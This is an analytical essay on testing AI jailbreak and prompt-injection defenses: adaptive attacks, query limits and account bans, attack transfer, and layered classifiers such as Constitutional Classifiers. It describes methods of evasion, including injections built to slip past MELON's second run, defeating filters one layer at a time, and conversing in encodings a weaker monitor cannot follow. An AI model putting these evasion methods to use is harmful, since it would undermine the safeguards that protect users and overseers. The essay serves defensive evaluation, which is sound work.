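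In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military codes, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy fully knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Security researchers now apply this principle to computer systems generally, because designs tend to leak and replacing a design takes much longer than replacing a key.

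Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume that the attacker knows the defense's design and has ample computing power. They want the result to reflect the strength of the defense rather than the limits of one attacker. For the same reason, they don't consider a defense secure just because breaking it takes a day of GPU time. They recommend that AI companies give human testers the details of every defense in the system.

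An evaluation can assume that the attacker knows the design without also assuming white-box access. Most of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues ran without the model's weights.

### The grey-box argument

In 2023, Neel Jain and colleagues tested some of the first defenses against GCG. They call white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal" and want researchers to concentrate on grey-box attackers, who cannot see the model's weights or the filters around it.

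Their main reason is realism. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's parameters secret, and Neel Jain and colleagues point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also get much of their security from keeping their parameters secret. They complain that academic research has neglected such systems in favor of white-box robustness.

They also doubt that white-box tests make sense for open models. Many have no safety training to defend. If a model has some, anyone with the weights can remove it by training the model further, so they don't need a jailbreak.

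Weights make a poor key, so treating them as one is a weak way to reconcile this with Kerckhoffs's principle. A developer can't replace them quickly, every answer reveals something about how the model behaves, and an attack found on a similar model may work without them. Neel Jain and colleagues list this last possibility as an open question, but they note in their review of image research that attackers broke detectors of adversarial images even when the detectors' weights were secret.

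### MELON with and without the secret

Nasr and colleagues measured the value of secrecy directly in one case, the prompt-injection defense MELON. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that an agent under a successful injection follows the injected text and largely ignores the user. Its next action *A* then satisfies

$$P(A\mid \text{user's request},\ \text{injected data})\approx P(A\mid \text{injected data}).$$

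This is why MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. Zhu and colleagues tested it against four published attacks. When they added a defensive prompt, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 0.32 percent of the time.

MELON works best if the attacker doesn't know about its second run. When Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Llama 3.3 70B without including any information about the defense in their search, 76 percent of attacks succeeded. By chance, the search had found injections that took effect in the real run but not in the second one. When they gave the search full access to the paper and the code, it quickly began producing injections designed to do this, and 95 percent of attacks succeeded. These injections make the malicious action depend on which request the agent has received, which breaks the approximation MELON relies on.

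The same search beat the undefended model every time, so MELON stopped 24 percent of attacks while its design was secret and 5 percent once the attacker knew it. Most of this limited protection came from secrecy. Feedback from the system seems to have helped the attacker more than knowing the design did, since AgentDojo's fixed attack never got past MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A key in Kerckhoffs's sense must be something MELON's operator can change after a leak. The wording of the neutral request is easy to change, but the attacker doesn't need the exact words. Zhu and colleagues chose a request that normally requires no tools, which limits how different a replacement could be.

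This evidence covers only one defense on one model. If Nasr and colleagues used the same 80 cases as in their other AgentDojo tests, the gap is about 15 cases, which is more than sampling error would normally produce, but their search also varied a lot between runs. MELON depends on a hidden check, so its results may not apply to a defense without a hidden component, such as a model trained to refuse.

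The uninformed attacker could also make up to 800 tries per case and see the agent's output each time, a large advantage that real attackers may lack. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can plant text in a web page or email but can't see what happens inside the agent. Such an attacker might have to succeed on the first try, and not knowing the design could then matter much more. An attacker who knows the design can build a copy of the system and practice on it, so secrecy is probably most useful when tries are also limited.

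### What a limit on tries does

If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* = 2 percent, as in the invented example, 100 tries give a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Suppose the company bans an account after three failed tries. One account then gives the attacker a chance of only about 6 percent, but more accounts restore it:

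| Accounts | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6% |
| 12 | 36 | 52% |
| 34 | 102 | 87% |
| 100 | 300 | 99.8% |

With the ban, the success rate determines how many accounts an attacker has to open. The average is 17, which is a minor obstacle if an account requires only an email address and a serious one if it requires an identity check.

An imperfect defense can be worth having if attackers' accounts are banned. Suppose a better filter cuts *p* from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. An attacker with unlimited tries still has an 86 percent chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries. With a limit of three tries per account, the same improvement raises the average number of accounts needed for one success from 17 to 167.

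This assumes that the company notices every failed try. If it notices only half of them and bans the account after the third one it notices, the attacker's chance of success per account rises from 6 to about 11 percent.

### Sessions, bans and honest users

A ban can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) proposed a threat model that covers both attackers and legitimate users. Most of them worked at Lakera, a security company that runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password.

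Their model counts sessions instead of single prompts. An attacker's session ends in failure if the defense stops every attack in it, and a user's session is complete if the defense blocks none of the user's prompts. This gives two measures:

$$\text{AFR}=P(\text{attacker's session fails}),\qquad \text{SCR}=P(\text{user's session is complete}).$$

The developer then chooses the defense that maximizes (1 − *λ*)·AFR + *λ*·SCR, where *λ* is the weight given to honest users.

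Pfister and colleagues ran a version of the game for about five weeks in late 2024 and collected roughly 280,000 prompts. They assigned players at random to different models and applications and varied the order of some defenses. The hardest level combined a detailed system prompt, a word filter and a second model that checked the conversation. Only 3 to 6 percent of the players who reached it got the password, depending on the application.

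Pfister and colleagues then calculated the effect of ending a session after the combined defense had flagged three prompts. This would have stopped 75 percent of the attacks that none of the individual defenses had caught. They call this an adaptive defense because it responds to earlier prompts in the session.

However, the calculation used sessions from a game without such a rule. Players could send obvious attacks at no risk, and many of the flags probably came from careless early tries. Someone who knew about the limit would be more careful or start a new session. The 75 percent figure therefore has the same weakness as a result on a fixed attack set.

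How often the combined defense wrongly blocks honest users depends heavily on what they ask. With GPT-4, it blocked 1.9 percent of a sample of ordinary chatbot prompts. It blocked 26 percent of a small set of harmless prompts, such as a request for tips on protecting a password, that Pfister and colleagues had written to resemble attacks.

If 1.9 percent of honest prompts are wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, only 0.6 percent of honest users would collect three flags in a session of 20 prompts. If the count carried over between sessions, about 30 percent would have three flags after 100 prompts. A company can avoid this by resetting the count after each session, but this also clears attackers' flags.

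Real errors are not independent. For example, the word filter blocked any prompt containing "password" or "secret", so most people would rarely trigger it, but someone who writes about computer security would trigger it constantly. Pfister and colleagues couldn't measure this because they had no real user sessions and built artificial ones from unrelated prompts. They also found that defensive system prompts made answers shorter and changed their content even when the model didn't refuse, a drawback that counting blocked prompts doesn't capture.

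### Attackers learn between tries

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries, but a real attacker reads the answer to one try before writing the next. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), by Devina Jain and colleagues, measured how much difference this makes.

The benchmark has 21 scenarios, most of them prompt injections or attempts to extract private data. In one, a model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker controls an author's reply to the reviewers. Another language model plays the attacker. It has up to 15 rounds, and after each one it receives the defender's answer and the result of the attack. The defender keeps no memory of earlier rounds.

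Three models played both roles, with five contests for each scenario and pairing, or 945 in total. The attack success rates depended strongly on how many rounds counted:

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
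| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The abstract that Devina Jain and colleagues published for ICML 2026 gives slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. Assuming that every later round had the same chance of success as the first, a tester would have predicted that about 5 percent of attacks would succeed within 15 rounds, less than half the actual figure.

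But the attacker's chance of winning a contest it had not yet won rose from about 0.3 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent in the second and third, then fell to between 0.5 and 0.8 percent in later rounds. This suggests that the attacker learned most from the defender's first answers. Once it had won the easier contests, mostly hard ones remained.

The first-round figures may be too low for an attacker who has only one try. Devina Jain and colleagues counted only the early successes in 15-round contests rather than running separate one-round contests, and an attacker with many rounds left may use the first one to probe.

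A smaller experiment separated the effect of learning from that of repetition. On three scenarios, two kinds of attacker each had 15 tries. The kind that could see its earlier tries and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests, and the kind that could not won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference remains large without them.

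Extra tries therefore helped the attacker little here unless the attacker could learn from them. Hiding information from the attacker might protect a system as much as limiting tries does. Hiding information is easier against prompt injection, where the attacker may never see the agent's answer, than against jailbreaks, where the attacker has to see the answer because it is what they want.

A better attacker also succeeds more often with the same number of tries, so a query budget means little unless the tester also identifies the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 won 17 percent of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 12 percent and GPT-5.4 won 5 percent.

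Defenders can benefit from memory too. In another experiment on three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time when the defender had no record of earlier rounds and 31 percent when it did. The rate fell to 15 percent when Devina Jain and colleagues rewrote the attacker's instructions for use against a defender with memory, but the new instructions evidently made the attacker worse, so 31 percent is the better estimate of the risk. A chatbot that remembers only the current conversation would lose this advantage whenever the attacker started a new one.

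### Practicing on another system

A limit on tries applies only to tries on the protected system. An attacker can search for a working attack elsewhere, without that limit, and then use it on the target.

Devina Jain and colleagues tested this with 62 successful attacks from their contests. They replayed each attack's full series of inputs three times against each of the three models. Replays succeeded 67 percent of the time against the original target and 12 percent against the other models.

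The average for other models combines pairs with very different results. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. GPT-5.4 was the harder of the two to attack, which fits the idea that attacks that beat a strong model often beat a weaker one. However, the 36 replays came from only 12 attacks, and the scenarios differed between the two groups of replays.

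Even 12 percent is high compared with the 0.3 percent success rate of a first try in the original contests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the replays used only attacks that had already worked once, and a replay could include several inputs. But they show why a ban after three tries may protect less than the formula suggests, since an attacker who arrives with a tested attack doesn't need many tries.

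The 67 percent figure also means that a third of replays failed against the same model that the attack had beaten. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single attempt doesn't prove that an attack is reliable or that the developer has fixed the problem.

### Soundness and cost need different tests

Nasr and colleagues mainly ask whether a defense is sound, meaning that even a capable attacker who knows how it works can't reliably get past it. Neel Jain and colleagues care more about how many resources an attack requires, which needs a different kind of test.

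To test whether a defense is sound, the tester should have its design, its code and, where possible, its weights, with no artificial limit on tries. This is reasonable even if no attacker will ever have the same access, because a research team may have a few weeks to find a weakness that the public will have years to look for. Full access helps make up for the difference.

A test of how much effort a jailbreak takes should place the same limits on the tester as the product places on its users. The tester might have a chat window and accounts that the company can ban, but no documents about the filters. The test should report the effort per success, such as the number of tries, accounts or hours. Based on the logs in *Adaptive Adversaries*, each success took about an hour of running time and a million tokens on average, counting failed contests and both models' tokens. Almost anyone could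 manage that, although the average covers very different scenarios, and six of the 21 had no successes.

An unsound defense can still make attacks harder. MetaSecAlign is not sound, but it raised the median number of tries in successful searches from 14 to 37. At three tries per account, the median successful search would take about 13 accounts instead of 5. That might deter ordinary spammers, but probably not a group that wants weapons instructions.

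Estimates of the effort an attack takes also go out of date faster. They change when someone publishes a better search algorithm, leaks the design or posts a working jailbreak. Neel Jain and colleagues ask whether researchers could prove a minimum amount of computation that any attack on a given defense would need. A proven minimum would be a more lasting guarantee, but they leave the question open.

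Until then, defense papers could report the attack success rate as a curve instead of a single number. For each budget *b*, the curve would give

$$S(b)=\text{share of requests on which the attacker succeeds within } b \text{ tries}.$$

A second curve for the same attack on the undefended system would show how much the defense slows the attacker. The paper should also state what the attacker knew about the defense's design, what it saw after each try, and whether it could start new sessions or accounts. Testers should run separate attacks for very low limits on tries, since an attacker with three tries will plan differently from one with a hundred.

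The shape of the curve shows more than a single success rate does. If the curve levels off well below 100 percent, either the remaining requests are hard or the attack has exhausted its strategies, and trying a different attack can help tell which. If it is still rising at the largest budget, as it was after 15 rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the final figure is a lower bound on what an attacker with more tries could achieve.

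## Whether layered safeguards change what must be tested

Researchers usually test jailbreak defenses one at a time, but a commercial chatbot has several. According to OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, the company's safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model combine refusal training, classifiers that check conversations, detection of misuse after the fact, and action against the people responsible. A developer can therefore accept that adaptive attacks break each defense on its own and still deny that its product is easy to jailbreak.

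### The case for testing the whole product

A filter that attackers can beat when it is the only defense may still be worth having, because an attack on a product has to meet several conditions at once. The prompt has to pass the input filter and still get the model to comply. The answer has to pass the output filter and still be useful to the attacker.

A trick that meets one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. The disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32 percent with the other, so someone who gets past the filters this way gets help from a much worse model.

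Developers also point out that serious harm takes many steps. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that it has placed barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who completes one step can still fail at the next. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier Anthropic paper, illustrate the idea with a simple model. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of *N* steps and needs all of them, the chance of finishing is

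$$0.6^N,$$

or about 0.6 percent for ten steps. Their own version also allows for partial answers, and they stress that it is not a precise estimate. The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. If one jailbreak works on every question, ten steps are hardly more difficult than one.

Testing the parts separately can also miss faults in how they fit together. During Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have beaten the whole system. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed, let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

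### What two layers add up to

Suppose two filters each let through 10 percent of attacks, and either can block a prompt on its own. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{past both})=P(\text{past A})\times P(\text{past B}\mid\text{past A}).$$

Testing two filters separately doesn't establish how many attacks get past both. If each misses 10 percent of attacks, the combined rate depends on how much their failures overlap. If they fail independently, the second stops 90 percent of what the first missed, and 1 percent of attacks get through. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, 10 percent get through. If 40 percent of the attacks that beat the first filter also beat the second, 4 percent get through, and if no attack beats both, none do.

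How the developer connects the filters also matters. To save computation, some products use a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. An attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one. If each misses 10 percent of attacks independently, the cascade lets through 10 percent at the first classifier and a tenth of the remaining 90 percent at the second, or 19 percent in total. Developers can compensate by making the first classifier very sensitive, since it escalates conversations rather than refusing them.

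These percentages describe a fixed collection of attacks. As with a single filter, an adaptive attacker would look for the few prompts that get past every layer and reuse them, so the 1 percent doesn't measure how often such an attacker would succeed.

Layered safeguards are much easier to get past when an attacker can see which layer blocked a prompt. If four independent filters each let through a tenth of random attempts, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs 10,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see which filter blocked the prompt may be able to get past them one at a time, in about 40 tries. This assumes that the attacker can change a prompt to pass one filter without making it fail an earlier one, which is often not possible, but it shows why multiplying miss rates can greatly overstate the difficulty of an attack.

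Safeguards are also likely to fail together because developers often train several filters on similar data, and the filters may be smaller models from the same family. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes another cause in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. AISI notes that if the main model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, a user and the main model can converse in a way the monitor can't follow. An unchanged filter could therefore become less useful when the developer upgrades the model it protects.

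### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented layered defense. The developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. A language model uses these rules to generate many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, while the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the output at any token.

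Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that get detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a field. They chose this goal because an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. The definition is reasonable for that threat, but it lets a system pass even if it leaks a good deal of harmful information.

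Of the 405 people invited to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000 per report, about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew how the system was built and tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards.

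None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

Many of the better results came from exploiting the grading. Participants reworded questions to be nearly harmless, or obtained very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grading, not the classifiers, was probably the weakest part of the setup. They also acknowledge that participants could earn money for answers with half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

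This was a much better test than running a stored list of prompts, because motivated people adapted their attacks to the whole system. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The small increases reported in the paper's abstract, 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7 percent in computation, come from a later version whose constitution was different and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that version automatically on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds held out of its training data. It blocked over 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The paper therefore contains good evidence that the prototype was hard to beat and that the later version was practical, but much weaker evidence that either system was both.

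Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a random sample of the participants' prompts:

| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | 14% |
| Trained model and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained model and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier, so the two did not always fail on the same inputs. This is useful evidence for layering, but the figure is an average over everything the participants tried, including their many failures, so it doesn't show how often their best attacks would have worked.

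### The successor

Later tests did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers beat a newer implementation of the same two-classifier design by spreading a harmful request across harmless-looking material and having the model disguise its answer. The input classifier received the request only in fragments, and the output classifier received text that could look harmless without the prompt. The attacks exploited a weakness shared by both layers, since neither checked the prompt and the answer together.

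Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. They then tried a two-stage cascade of these classifiers to save computation. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's internal state as it generates text. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

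Paid testers attacked all four systems with eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that answered more than five of them at half the detail of an unprotected model. The computation figures set the added computation of the two-classifier system at 100:

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computation |
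|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the two-classifier system added about as much computation as the 23.7 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final version adds less than 1 percent. It refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary queries, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but judging by the table, most of the improvement seems to have come before the new design.

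The evidence that each version was more robust than the last is weaker. With one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the final version's rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. The old two-classifier system's rate of 0.019 falls inside that range. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and a rate per query depends on how people search as well as on the defense.

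Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one who found its only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. The total is the better measure of effort per success because it includes the people who found nothing, but it depends on who the testers were. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final version therefore shows that this group of testers found it hard to beat. A stronger claim would require experts with similar tools to attack the final version and fail.

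Cunningham and colleagues also checked directly whether the layers make the same mistakes, by comparing the classifiers' scores on about 7,000 stored conversations in which people had attempted jailbreaks. The scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and combining the probe with an external classifier blocked more attacks than combining two external ones. This fits the idea that layers should work in different ways. However, none of the stored attacks was designed to fool a probe and a classifier together, and the correlation could be higher for attacks that are.

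### Tests of products in use

AISI has tested the safeguards of most leading developers, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it examined. In its report, AISI measures progress by how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on biological safeguards. For another model, released six months later, it took over seven hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes such gains to additional layers, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

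Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, calls the time needed to jailbreak a model "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Each figure comes from one expert team, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Davies reports about five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others five hours. A developer may add a layer for only one kind of harm, so evidence that a product resists biological misuse doesn't apply to everything else it is supposed to refuse.

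More recent results are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

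Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, an attacker can use it to find jailbreaks without hours of manual work by an expert.

OpenAI's 2026 documents report more about testing effort and individual layers than about what it takes to defeat the whole product. For GPT-5.6, the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, far more than university researchers can afford. But GPU hours are evidence of robustness only when combined with what the search found and how its results changed as it went on.

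OpenAI also says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, addresses it and tests again. Being able to make repairs is an advantage of a hosted product, since nobody can repair copies of an open model that users have already downloaded. A repeat test shows that the reported attack no longer works, but testers have to search for variations to find out whether any of them still do.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one layer, the model's own refusals, and the figures do not include the classifiers. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier periods to check that they had not started working again, which is a good use of a fixed attack set. It also ran new automated attacks to look for unknown weaknesses.

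### Stacked detectors

Nasr and colleagues doubt that more layers solve the problem. They write that their adaptive attacks kept getting past the model and every detector they evaluated, even with several guardrails combined. They still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defense.

"The Attacker Moves Second" provides weaker evidence on combinations of defenses than on single defenses. It evaluated each of the twelve defenses in isolation, and its discussion of stacking gives no attack success rate for any particular stack. Its attacks on detectors were also prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, and the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a product would normally hide.

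The detectors they tested were also poor candidates for combining with one another. Apart from Google's Model Armor, whose design is not public, all were small language classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages, with no sign of an attempt to override the user, so a second detector of the same kind would probably miss them too. This is good evidence against stacking similar detectors, but weaker evidence against combining layers that check different information, such as a prompt filter, a probe inside the model and a review of the account's history.

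Anthropic's results are closer to those of Nasr and colleagues than they first seem, because attackers eventually found universal jailbreaks for three of the four versions in the 2026 paper. The disagreement is mainly about whether it matters that this took many hours, which is again the difference between a sound defense and one that makes attacks require more effort.

### The problem of opacity

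Outsiders should test the product if the product is what counts, but Rando and colleagues object that this makes scientific progress hard to measure. A commercial chatbot has filters and other processing around the model, and a researcher attacking it often can't tell which parts are present. When an attack fails, the researcher doesn't know whether the model refused or a filter intervened. Unannounced updates add to the uncertainty.

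AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 supports this objection, because even a government institute that works with the developer could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their method for security reasons, so other researchers can't rebuild the system exactly.

Safeguards that respond to a user's history also make testing harder. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more when the company has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. A tester with a new account may therefore face different defenses from an attacker with a long record of suspicious requests, even if both use the same product on the same day.

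Whole-system tests can be useful even when testers can't see the individual layers, although this opacity is a good reason to distrust comparisons between products. A working jailbreak reveals a weakness in the tested version, even if nobody knows which layer failed. Opacity is a bigger problem for claims that a system is safe, because those claims rest on failed attacks.

Developers could reduce the problem without publishing their filters. They could give outside testers the unchanging versions that Schwinn and colleagues ask for, along with a record of which layer blocked each attempt, and let the same testers return after a repair. These records would help the attacker by letting a search defeat one layer at a time, so a failure to break the system would be stronger evidence that it is robust.

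### What each kind of test can support

Someone who proposes a new filter usually can't test it inside a commercial product, and it would be unreasonable to demand that. A paper on a single component can claim that it makes attacks harder if an attack adapted to the component needs more tries or more computation, or succeeds less often, than the same kind of attack on a system without it. If the paper proposes the component as an additional layer, the most useful figure is how many attacks it stops among those that get past the other layers. The miss rate on all attacks can be misleading, because a filter that catches 90 percent of them adds nothing if the existing layers catch the same 90 percent.

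A strong result for one component can carry over to a product. If a filter reads everything, can block on its own and holds up under adaptive attack, adding layers that only block can't weaken the protection it gives. This no longer holds if the developer puts the filter behind a less sensitive one in a cascade, or if an error lets text through after the filter has flagged it. Breaking a filter on its own doesn't prove that the product is broken, because the same attacks might fail against the model's refusals or produce useless answers.

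A claim that a product with layered safeguards is robust needs an adaptive test of the whole product, in which attackers know about all the layers and try to beat them together. Multiplying the results of separate tests is not a substitute, because it assumes that the layers fail independently, and an adaptive attacker tries to make them fail together. The claim should also state which version was tested, which kinds of harm the test covered and how skilled the testers were.

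If the developer counts account bans among its layers, the test has to include them. In Anthropic's first contest, Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only after the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, and participants evidently kept trying after that. Their result covers the model and its filters. A product that also bans such users could be harder to attack, but how much harder depends on how easily attackers can open new accounts, which a contest with registered participants doesn't measure.
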